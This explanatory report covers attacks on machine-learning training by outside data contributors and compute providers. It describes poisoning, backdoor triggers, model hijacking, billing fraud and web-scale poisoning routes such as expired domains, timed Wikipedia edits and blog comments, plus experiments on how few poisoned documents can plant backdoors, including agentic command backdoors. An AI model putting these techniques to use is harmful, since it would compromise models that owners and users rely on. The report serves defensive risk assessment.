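# How outside data contributors and compute providers expose machine learning training to attack

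## How a model is trained and what an attacker can aim for

In machine learning, a computer derives a program's behaviour from examples, instead of a programmer writing rules for it. The resulting program is called a model, and the process that produces it is called training. Training requires many examples and a lot of computing time, and the model owner (the person or organisation for whom the model is made and who is accountable for it) often gets one or both from outsiders. A data contributor is any outsider whose text, images, labels or ratings are used in training, whether or not they know it. A compute provider is an outsider whose machines run some or all of the training. An attacker could influence or observe the system at either of these points, and the set of all such points is the system's attack surface.

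In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known attack on training to 2006, well before today's chatbots. It targeted software that generated detection signatures for computer worms. Two years later, researchers attacked a spam filter by training it on spam filled with words from legitimate mail, which made it block ordinary messages.

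### One step of training

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it turns an input into an output. A small image classifier has thousands of them and a large language model has billions. They usually start out random, and the training program improves them over many small steps. At each step it draws a random handful of examples, the batch, and runs the model on them. It then computes the loss, a single number for how far the model's answers lie from the correct ones, averaged over the batch. From the loss it works out the gradient, which records for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Then it moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, give the standard rule, which in words reads:

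new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient on the current batch

The learning rate is a small positive number that sets the length of the move.

For example, a toy model might predict a taxi fare by multiplying the distance in kilometres by one weight, where the true fare is 3 euros a kilometre. If the weight is 2 and the batch contains a 1 km ride that cost 3 euros and a 2 km ride that cost 6, the model predicts 2 and 4 euros, which are too low by 1 and 2. With squared error as the loss, the average loss is (1 + 4) / 2 = 2.5 and the gradient is −5. At a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × (−5) = 2.5, which is closer to the correct value of 3, and the average loss on the same two rides drops to 0.625.

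Suppose someone changes the price of the 2 km ride in the second record to zero. The gradient on that batch becomes +7, and the same rule moves the weight to 1.3, away from the true value. The training program still applied the rule correctly, but to a batch that someone else had altered. A person who runs the machine can attack training without changing the data, either by writing 1.3 into memory directly or by leaving the weight at 2 and reporting that the step took place.

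The old weights in the rule come from the previous step or, at the first step, from random numbers or a model that another organisation has already trained. The learning rate is a setting that often changes on a schedule during the run. The gradient depends on the old weights, the choice of loss and the batch, and the batch depends on the dataset and the random draw. With a million examples and batches of a thousand, one full pass through the data (an epoch) takes a thousand steps, and a run may make several passes.

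Long runs crash, so the training program periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the training state from which someone can resume or repeat the run. This requires more than the weights. In *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking fine-tuning on rented machines, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) also include the state of the random-number generator, the positions in the learning-rate schedule and the data, and the running averages of past gradients and their squares kept by AdamW, a common refinement of the update rule. If any of these is missing, the resumed run can take a different path, even though the saved weights look plausible. Saving all this at every step would take a lot of time and storage. According to *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the common practice is to save the weights at every k-th step, where k is the checkpointing interval. For the steps in between,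 the model owner has only the logs.

### From web text to human ratings

Large language models go through this loop several times, with different data each time. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the sequence with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Newer models add stages, but the outline still applies.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in raw text taken largely from the internet. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is whatever token comes next in the text. An attacker who writes a page used in training therefore controls both the input and the correct answer.

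Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. For a chatbot, this dataset contains model answers to sample requests, which people write or select, and the loss again measures how well the model predicts each next token. A common way to reduce how many numbers must be trained at this stage is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Xia and colleagues use in their experiments. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to a large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers and thin matrices of rank 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

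Models also learn from human ratings, but less directly. People compare alternative answers to the same request and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to score answers as the raters would. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The raters' preferences therefore affect how every later answer is scored, even though the raters write no text for the model to imitate.

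### What an attacker can want

The crudest aim is to lower the model's accuracy. Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues (2019), in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning*, cite an experiment on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin. Malicious records at a rate of 8% changed the predicted dose by 75.06% for half of the patients. The experiment used poisoning, which means putting chosen examples into the training data to change what the model learns. Vassilev and colleagues use the word for any interference during training, including tampering with the weights, but the narrower sense separates what a data contributor can do from what requires control of the machines. They also note that attacks on overall accuracy usually show up in standard performance measures, because the damage is large and general, but by then the owner has already paid for the training run.

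A more careful attacker plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal and leaves ordinary behaviour intact. That signal is the trigger. Imagine a filter that blocks abusive comments reliably, except that it passes any comment containing one odd phrase. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) puts the condition in two equations. If x is an ordinary input with correct answer y, and τ(x) is the same input with the trigger added, the backdoored model f satisfies

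f(x) = y and f(τ(x)) = y_t

where y_t is the answer the attacker picked. Poisoning is the usual way to get there. Some of the training examples carry the trigger, and the model learns to associate it with y_t. As *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) explains, the attacker may change the labels on those examples to the wanted answer (a dirty-label attack) or leave the true labels in place (clean-label). The clean-label variety matters where outsiders can submit examples but someone else labels them. A backdoor can also enter without any help from data contributors. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) includes a case in which the victim has clean data but too little computing power, and the third party hired to train the model inserts the backdoor before handing it back.

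An attacker can also aim to make a model perform a second task of the attacker's choosing. *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* (Salem, Backes and Zhang, 2021) introduced this attack, called model hijacking, which uses poisoned data to make an image classifier do something else as well, such as recognise faces. The model's owner pays for the hosting and takes the blame for the second task.

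Other attackers copy the model or its training data without changing the model. A hospital that rents machines to fine-tune a model on patient records has to put those records where the training program can read them. In the arrangement that Xia and colleagues study, the provider holds both the data and the training state in readable form. Both the records and the finished weights may be worth stealing, since the weights would otherwise cost a full training run to produce.

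The last aim is fraud. For example, a provider might run only 700 of the 1,000 training steps a customer ordered, invent loss values for the other 300 and bill for all of them. Providers have this incentive wherever they are paid for the work they report, as *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) points out about networks that reward people for contributing computing power. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) considers a trainer who skips a whole stage and forges the digital fingerprint of the weights it should have produced. Xia and colleagues list less obvious ways to cut costs, including smaller batches and a cheaper starting model. A provider who cheats this way would probably prefer the model to be good enough that nobody asks questions, so a delivered model with a plausible loss curve does not prove that the agreed training took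 place.

All of these attacks differ from attacks on a finished model, where the weights are fixed and the attacker works through the inputs. Someone may craft an image that an honestly trained classifier gets wrong, or question a language model until it repeats private text from its training data. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an image classifier that researchers repurposed to count squares using only specially made queries, which resembles hijacking in its effect but involves no tampering with training. An attack during training changes the data, labels, code or weights before the model is finished, or copies or fakes the work while it is under way. A backdoor attack involves both stages, because the attacker plants the behaviour during training and must later get the trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control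 at both times.

### Why an ordinary test does not find a backdoor

Before accepting a model, its owner normally counts how many correct answers it gives on a test set, which consists of examples held back from training. Goodfellow (2018) explains in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that this practice assumes training and test examples are drawn independently from the same source. If future inputs also come from that source, the test score is a fair estimate of how accurate the model will be in use. An attacker can break the assumption of a shared source by choosing inputs that the source would rarely produce, and the assumption of independence by sending the same successful input every time. Goodfellow was writing about inputs crafted against finished models, but the reasoning applies at least as well to backdoor triggers, since an attacker who wants the backdoor to stay hidden will choose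 a trigger that is rare in normal use.

Suppose a classifier gets 99% of clean images right and every image with the trigger wrong. On 10,000 clean test images it scores about 9,900, the same as an equally accurate classifier without this flaw. If a fraction q of the test images contained the trigger, the measured accuracy would be 0.99 × (1 − q). One triggered image in 10,000 therefore lowers the expected score from 99% to 98.99%, while random variation in which images are chosen for the test set typically moves the score by about 0.1 percentage points. Lowering the score by one full point would take about 100 triggered images. A larger set of clean test images measures the 99% more precisely but still doesn't reveal the failure.

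Two measurements, taken on different inputs, describe such a model. *LoRA as Oracle* defines clean accuracy as performance on unmodified examples and attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs for which the model gives the attacker's answer. The classifier above would have a clean accuracy of 99% and, if every error is the one the attacker wanted, an attack success rate of 100%. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) came close to these figures in *BadNets* with a digit classifier that mislabelled 0.48% of clean images, slightly fewer than a classifier trained without the attack, and over 99% of images with the trigger.

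One set of weights can produce both behaviours because they seldom conflict. Training lowers the average loss over all examples, including the poisoned ones. In those examples the trigger predicts the answer very well, so gradient updates strengthen the weights that respond to it. Clean images lack the trigger and barely activate those weights, so training on them does little to weaken the response.

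*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* points out that in realistic conditions a defender does not know which trigger was used, if any. The defender therefore cannot simply add the trigger to the test set. Guessing is feasible only in the smallest cases. A black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels can take 512 patterns and sit in 676 places on an image of 28 by 28 pixels, and a computer could try all of the roughly 346,000 combinations. But the attacker does not have to use a small patch. Vassilev and colleagues mention sunglasses, natural-looking reflections and changes spread over the entire image.

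## Why rising costs bring in outsiders, and what each of them can change

A model owner who cannot test for an unknown trigger can still ask who had the opportunity to plant one. For most models, that includes several outsiders, and the usual explanation is cost. Salem and colleagues argue in the introduction to their hijacking paper that training takes so much computing power and good data that individuals struggle to do it alone, so more parties join in, and each one gives an attacker another way into the training. They offer no figures. Later figures support the argument fairly well for computing power, though developers also rent machines for reasons other than saving money.

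### How fast training costs have grown

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of training 41 models released up to the end of 2023. Each ranked among the ten largest of its time by training compute, the total number of calculations in a training run. The estimates cover energy and hardware for the final run, but count only the value the chips lost during that run. On that basis, the cost has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, which compounds to a factor of about 1,100 over eight years. The 90% confidence interval for the annual factor is 2.0 to 2.9, which compounds to between 256 and about 5,000 over the same period.

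The most expensive model in the study was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, at $40 million. Cottier and colleagues projected that the costliest run would reach about $1 billion by the start of 2027. So far the increase looks slower. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the costliest run in the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing and spending in AI. It finds a roughly tenfold rise from GPT-4 to July 2026, or about 2.0 times a year. A rate of 2.4 would have produced an eighteenfold rise. But developers publish little about their newest models, so the chart may be missing a more expensive run.

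Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a steeper growth rate for training costs, 3.5 times a year. Two other estimates on the same page imply a similar rate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020, and chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023. Dividing the first by the second gives cost growth of about 3.4 times a year. These rates may differ from the one in Poleg's chart because they cover different periods and different selections of models. Even at the slowest rate, training costs at least double every year.

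A developer also has to pay for far more than one final training run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments. Epoch AI attributes $4.1 billion of Anthropic's about $9.7 billion in 2025 expenses to training, based on company projections reported in the press. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The 2026 figure presumably includes the cost of serving customers, so the comparison overstates the growth in training costs.

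### Renting machines instead of buying them

Cottier and colleagues estimate that the machines used to train GPT-4 would have cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the $40 million cost of the training run. The purchase price is higher because the hardware outlasts the run. In their model, a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year, so a $30,000 chip loses about $2,400 during a three-month run. The buyer must still pay the other $27,600 upfront and then find more work for the chip. A developer who rents pays by the hour and returns the machine afterwards.

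Renting is expensive per hour, though. Cottier and colleagues found that pricing training runs at cloud rental rates made them about twice as expensive, on average, as owning the hardware. They consider this an overestimate for frontier developers, who usually own their hardware or negotiate private deals. If renting does cost twice as much per hour, owning is cheaper once the machines are busy more than half the time. A company that trains a few models a year uses them far less than that, but one that trains constantly would save money by owning, if it could raise the capital. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre requires $38 billion up front.

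Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter, according to Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The table below compares Epoch's estimates of the capacity five leading developers used with the ownership information in its *AI Chip Owners*. Capacity is given in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed.

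| Developer | Capacity used in December 2025, in millions of H100-equivalents (90% interval) | Who owned most of the machines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Cloud companies, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent company, Meta, which also rents some |
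| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | The company itself, some of it jointly with others |

OpenAI and Anthropic have no rich parent company and rent nearly all the machines they use, which is consistent with the cost of buying driving developers to outsiders. But xAI owned most of its machines even when it was independent, before SpaceX acquired it. Its training run for Grok 4 was also the largest known to Epoch AI in July 2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. High costs therefore make renting likely, but developers can avoid it if investors will pay for a data centre.

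Speed is another reason to rent. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and developers short of capacity may not want to wait. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, which Epoch AI notes may include a large premium. At the full rate, about two and a half years of rent would equal the $38 billion it costs to build a gigawatt data centre, so the deal is hard to explain as a way of saving money.

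The same deal puts Anthropic's work on machines that belong to a competitor. In other cases, the customer may not know whose machines it is using. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft gets some of its capacity from smaller cloud companies and rents it to its own customers. Those customers have contracts with Microsoft, but another company owns the hardware and may have staff in the building.

### Taking data from others instead of producing it

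Measured prices are harder to find for data, but rough arithmetic shows why pretraining text comes from the web. Suppose a developer wants a trillion tokens of English, about 750 billion words, and pays people $20 an hour to write 500 words an hour. Each word costs 4 cents, so the whole dataset costs $30 billion. Copying that much text from the web costs a tiny fraction of that sum, but the developer then trains on pages by millions of authors it has never dealt with. Google and Meta also depend on outside authors, even though they own their chips.

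Fine-tuning data costs far less. At the same rate, 16,000 sample answers of 300 words each would cost $192,000, which a large company could easily pay its own staff to write. It may still go to a data vendor because its staff lack the knowledge. Answers about heart medication, for example, should come from someone who understands the subject, and few software companies employ cardiologists. A vendor can recruit such experts for many customers at once and deliver sooner than a company that has to hire them itself. But the vendor then holds material from many customers, so a breach at a company such as Mercor, which supplies developers with expert contractors, can affect several of them.

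Developers sometimes need outsiders, however large their budget or cheap their chips, because someone else holds the only copy of the data. A hospital's case notes, for example, describe real patients, so a developer cannot commission a second set. To train on them, the developer has to either obtain the records from the hospital or use federated learning, in which each record holder trains locally and shares model updates.

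### A 7-billion-parameter example

Suppose a company wants a language model to draft replies to its customers. It downloads a model with 7 billion weights, also called parameters, that another organisation pretrained on web text. It buys 16,000 sample replies from a data vendor and fine-tunes the model on them using rented machines. With batches of 32 examples and two passes through the data, the run takes 1,000 steps.

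The computing bill is modest. Updating all the weights with AdamW requires keeping four numbers per weight in memory: the weight itself, its gradient and the two running averages. At four bytes each, they take up 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Low-rank adaptation would need much less. The company might rent an eight-chip server for two days, which would cost $1,152 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Buying one for two days' work would make little sense. The vendor's 16,000 replies would cost far more, about $192,000 at the writing rate assumed above.

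The thousandfold rise in frontier costs therefore hardly affects what this company pays for its own run, but it means the company could never afford to pretrain a comparable model and has to start from someone else's. If the pretraining text ran to a trillion tokens and the vendor's replies to 400 tokens each, the company could read only 0.00064% of the text that shaped its model, because it received the rest already trained into the weights.

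### Who can reach which part of the update

To judge its exposure, the company should first make an inventory of everyone who had access to any part of the training. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers on machine learning can help one another, divide the process into eight roles that can serve as a starting list:

- Data owners supply the raw material, and data providers turn it into datasets.
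- Code providers write the software libraries.
- Model providers share model designs or pretrained models.
- Model trainers run the training.
- Model owners receive the result, service providers make it available, and clients use it.

The survey also distinguishes honest-but-curious parties, which follow the agreed procedure but use everything they see, from malicious parties, which depart from it. An inventory should therefore record both what each party can read and what it can change, since a party that can't change anything can still copy a great deal. It should also record what the owner can still see, because that limits which checks are possible later.

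The table below applies this to the terms of the update rule: the old weights, the learning rate, and the gradient, along with the batch it is computed from. The closest role in Duddu and colleagues' list is in brackets.

| Party | Can read | Can change in the update rule | What the model owner can still see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web author (data owner) | Their own pages | The batch, if the page ends up in the dataset | The collected text and its web address, but rarely who wrote it or why |
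| Dataset host (data provider) | The entire dataset it distributes | The batch, by adding, removing or editing any example | The downloaded copy, and any earlier copy to compare it with |
| Paid annotator (data owner) | The items they work on and the instructions | The correct answers in the batch, or the ratings that train the reward model | The labels, and what other annotators chose for the same items |
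| Data vendor (data provider) | The examples it delivers and the customer's instructions | The batch | The delivered examples, but often not who wrote each one |
| Code supplier (code provider) | Nothing directly, but its code can read whatever the training program reads | Every term, while its code runs | The source code, if it is open, and which version is installed |
| Supplier of the pretrained model (model provider) | Nothing of the owner's | The old weights at the first step | The weights and the model's behaviour, but often not the data behind them |
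| Cloud host (no separate role) | Data, code and weights, unless the hardware keeps them encrypted in use | Every term, if it abuses its control of the machines | The owner's own program and its output, which all pass through the host's machines |
| Managed training service (model trainer) | Data, settings and weights | Every term, because it runs the update itself | The finished model and whatever logs and checkpoints the service supplies |

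The first four parties can change only the batch. Duddu and colleagues point out that data owners and data providers cannot alter hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate. They can still influence the gradient strongly through the examples they supply. An annotator who rates answers influences it indirectly, through the reward model.

The table shows a greater risk from code providers than the survey, which lists them among the parties without access to the training data. The survey is right about a supplier who publishes a library and never hears from its users. But the library runs inside the training program with the same permissions, so a malicious version could copy the data to an outside server. Whether it succeeds depends on the machine's network settings, so the company should check what its training program is allowed to connect to.

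Duddu and colleagues have no separate role for a company that only rents out machines, but an owner can see more of the training on a rented machine than in a managed training service. With a managed service, the owner uploads the data and settings and gets a model back. With a rented machine, the owner installs the training program, chooses the libraries and can watch the run. The host still controls the hardware and the software beneath the owner's program, and it could abuse that control. To do so, it would have to interfere with a program the owner is running, whereas a managed service could run a different program from the start.

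Training can be attacked even when the cloud provider is trustworthy. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018), an early survey, distinguishes hostile providers from honest ones whose other customers try to steal the model or interfere with its training. The survey also treats some training settings as inaccessible to a cloud provider. That assumption no longer seems safe, because a provider that can read the machine's memory can also read the settings stored there.

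The company can check that the inventory is complete by comparing it with the four attacker capabilities Vassilev lists in a presentation of the US standards institute's taxonomy. The four data parties control the training set. The pretrained-model supplier and whoever runs the training control the model, and the code supplier controls the source code. Query access, the ability to send inputs to the model and read its answers, belongs mostly to users of the finished model.

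For the company in the example, every row needs at least one name. The company has no list of the web authors whose pages went into pretraining. It also never saw the dataset host's copy, which went to the organisation that pretrained the model. It does know the vendor and can read all 16,000 replies, which would take about 530 hours at two minutes each. It should ask whether the vendor subcontracts any of the work. The code supplier's row will contain dozens of names, because a typical training program installs many libraries that in turn depend on others. For compute, the company should record both the firm that bills it and the firm that owns the machines.

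The company should not assume that only one of these parties could be hostile. Khalid and colleagues count 15 threat models for their four actors, because any one or more of the four might be untrustworthy. Eight parties allow 255 combinations, and attackers who cooperate can sometimes do more than each could alone. Working through all 255 would waste time, but a defence against one party should not depend on another party's honesty unless the company has some reason to trust that other party. For example, a log of the data used in training provides little protection against the provider that wrote it.

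### Dataset-level and training-level adversaries

*Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) separates attackers by how much of the training they control. A dataset-level adversary can change the training data but not the training procedure. A training-level adversary runs the training and can change any part of it, including the data. The four data parties in the table are potential dataset-level adversaries, and a managed training service is a potential training-level adversary. A cloud host or code supplier becomes a training-level adversary if it uses its access to take over the run.

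The supplier of a pretrained model is harder to classify because it has no control over the company's 1,000 fine-tuning steps but had complete control over the much longer pretraining run. The company inherits the results of that run, including the effects of anything the web authors managed to put into the pretraining data.

A training-level adversary can produce every model that a dataset-level adversary can. Let T be the agreed procedure and D the agreed dataset, so that honest training produces the weights T(D). A dataset-level adversary replaces D with an altered dataset D′, and honest training then produces T(D′). A training-level adversary receives D and can run any procedure, so it can also swap D for D′ and follow T to produce T(D′).

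The reverse is not true, as the earlier taxi-fare model shows. In that example, a false price of zero for the 2 km ride moved the weight to 1.3 instead of 2.5. For any price p in that record, the new weight is 1.3 + 0.2p. If the owner rejects prices below 0 or above 20 euros, someone who controls only that record can only set the weight between 1.3 and 5.3 in that step. The person running the machine can insert a price of 1,000 euros after the check, or skip the calculation and write 50 into memory as the weight.

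Jia and colleagues describe how this freedom helps an attacker plant a backdoor. A provider can use as many poisoned examples as it likes, because it never has to show them to the client. It can also change the training procedure to make the backdoor harder to find. One published attack, the Wasserstein backdoor, trains a second model to generate triggers while comparing how the victim model represents clean and triggered images internally. A data contributor cannot do this, because the attack requires access to the victim model during training. In extreme cases, the attacker may be able to create a backdoor only by changing the order of genuine examples.

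An outsider with less control over training can still pose a greater risk. A single poisoned web page can affect every developer whose dataset includes it, and its author may be anonymous, whereas a compute provider can attack only its own customers, who know its name and can switch to another provider. Poisoned data is also harder to get rid of than a malicious provider. If the company in the example changes providers, the old one loses its access, but the company still copies the vendor's replies to the new machines.

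The evidence left afterwards also differs. If the vendor included 50 poisoned replies, they remain in the company's copy of the dataset, where someone may find them years later. If the provider added the same 50 replies in memory during the run, the company's copy stays clean, so inspecting it would not reveal the attack. When the trainer is the suspect, Jia and colleagues rule out defences that search the training data, because the client cannot know that the provider trained on the dataset it claims to have used.

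## Judging the risk from public web data

To damage a model through public web text, an attacker must get hostile content into the training set, and training on that content must then change the model as the attacker intended. Most studies measure one of these steps and assume the other, so a developer has to combine results from both kinds of study to estimate the risk.

### Expired addresses and timed edits

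Researchers studying poisoning long assumed that the attacker could change the dataset and asked what would follow. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked whether an outsider could get hostile examples into real datasets. They found two ways to do it, both of which exploited how the publishers released the data.

Large image datasets often contain only captions and web addresses, because of storage costs, copyright and privacy. Each user downloads the images later, from whoever owns the addresses by then. When a domain name's owner stops paying for it, the name lapses and anyone can buy it. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 of its 408 million captioned images, for $60 a year. To test whether fewer images would be enough, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images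 in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The other route was Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the program that made the snapshots visited articles in a predictable order. An edit made shortly before the visit would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer reversed it afterwards. Carlini and colleagues edited nothing themselves, but estimated from public edit records that well-timed edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia documents. The median across the other languages they studied was 8.2%. They doubted that anyone would get that far in practice, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers.

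The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already bought expired domains for this purpose. In a dataset of 3.3 million images, they found one domain that had changed both its owner and its pictures, and it returned advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M either. Both searches covered image datasets and are now several years old, so they provide little evidence about attacks on text or more recent attacks.

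### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. Pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled websites, make up 97%. The researchers therefore studied attacks through the comment sections under articles and blog posts, where almost anyone can write. The attacker doesn't need to control the site or know which pages a developer will use.

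Their estimate follows a comment through three stages:

- **Finding a page with comments.** They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them.
- **Surviving text extraction.** In saved copies of those pages, they replaced existing comments with their own text. They then ran a program that keeps a page's main text and discards menus and other clutter. It kept 71.9% of the inserted comments.
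- **Surviving the filters.** Rules on length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the remaining pages. A language filter kept 40.4% of those because they were in English, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters passed about 5.5%.

Multiplying the three rates gives the chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page succeeds:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

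The paper's introduction gives 0.15%, but the measured rates multiply to 0.13%. The difference is small beside the other uncertainties.

This figure includes pages where the attacker has nowhere to write. The strict inclusion probability, the chance that content placed on a web page ends up in the final training set, is much higher. For a comment already on a page, it is 0.719 × 0.055, or about 4%. Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of documents to show how much text an attacker could affect through this route. That comparison assumes the attacker comments on every suitable page in the crawl, which is unlikely.

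Graf and colleagues found that buying ad space on other people's pages doesn't get an advertiser's words into the training text. A page usually contains only an empty slot and a script that fetches the ad when a visitor arrives. Common Crawl saves the page without running its scripts, so the slot stays empty. The researchers examined more than a million ad slots on 330,567 saved pages and found no text ads. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, about three-quarters of the slots held an ad in a separate frame, whose contents are not part of the page's own text. A few slots contained readable text, but advertisers had written none of it. The result does not cover sponsored articles, which the site itself publishes.

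For an attacker who picks pages at random, even 0.13% is probably too high. Comments on a page show that somebody could once post there, but a stranger may not be able to post today. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only about 23% of pages with comments accepted them without an account. They posted test comments only on their own copies of a blogging system, so the estimate doesn't account for moderation and spam filters on live sites. A crawler also has to visit the page after the comment appears, but the simulation used pages the crawler had already saved.

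An attacker who chose pages selectively could get more comments through than estimated, because the filters are public and seem to judge mainly the page around the comment. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, and rewording them over several rounds did not significantly improve their survival. The estimate is also based on one developer's filters, so a company with different filters could be more or less exposed.

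### How many poisoned documents a model needs

Researchers used to express how much poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data, and one earlier pretraining experiment used 0.1%. If the required percentage stayed the same as models grew, large models would be safer than small ones, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to supply more poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and datasets.

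Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. Each model's data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict, and it is very high for gibberish. A rise of 50 meant the text was visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents did not produce a working backdoor.

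In the experiment, 250 documents were enough to attack both the largest model and a 600-million-parameter model trained on 12 billion tokens. The documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. If the attack had required a fixed 0.1% of the training text, it would have taken about 155,000 documents of the same length for the largest model and about 7,100 for the smaller one. If the number of documents needed is fixed, a larger dataset doesn't make the attack harder, and it gives the attacker more places to put them.

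Clean text probably does little to weaken the backdoor because it rarely contains the trigger, just as clean images barely affected the backdoored classifier described earlier. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, with similar results. They then tried a different backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Its success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

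The percentage of poisoned data may still be the better measure of risk when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. The model also learns from clean data about the inputs the attacker wants to spoil, so the clean data should counteract the poison. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how a language model's general quality, measured on clean text, falls as the poisoned share of its pretraining tokens rises. It does not test backdoors.

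Later experiments support the idea of a fixed count, but the count is not always 250. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs testing a backdoor in a 4-billion-parameter AI agent, a model that acts through software tools. Success depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the training set, and success became common only from about 1,000. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch languages, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%. Raising the learning rate reduced the number needed from 90 to 20. The count therefore depends at least on the training settings, and probably also on the model and the behaviour.

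Adding clean data is a poor defence against a fixed number of poisoned examples, and in fine-tuning it can make the attack stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poison that gives a model a hidden persona. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the persona appeared at average rates of 39.4% to 61.2% when poison made up 2% to 15% of the training set, but at most 4.9% when poison made up 60% or more. Clean data strengthened the attack only when the clean examples were of the same kind as the poisoned ones. When the clean examples were general instruction data, the persona almost never appeared. These are fine-tuning results, so they may not carry over to pretraining.

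The 250-document result also concerns an unusually easy behaviour, producing gibberish. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that this is very different from stealing data, and that the models tested were much smaller than the leading ones. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more harmful backdoor, meant to make an agent issue a command chosen by the attacker. They added poison to web text, pretrained models on it, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer's command line.

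The backdoor worked well in the largest model, which had 4 billion parameters, when 0.1% of a 100-billion-token dataset was poisoned. The researchers gave the model 32 attempts at each prompt. When the trigger was text that occurs naturally on the victim's machine, the model issued the command at least once for 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so for 10.5%. In a single run with the rare string and only 2,500 poisoned documents, it did so for 1.4% of prompts, or in 0.07% of individual attempts.

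Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment contained. So an amount of poisoned text that reliably produced gibberish almost never produced the harmful command. One run is weak evidence for an exact rate, and even a rare failure could matter in an agent that performs millions of tasks. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor.

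### Whether later training removes the effect

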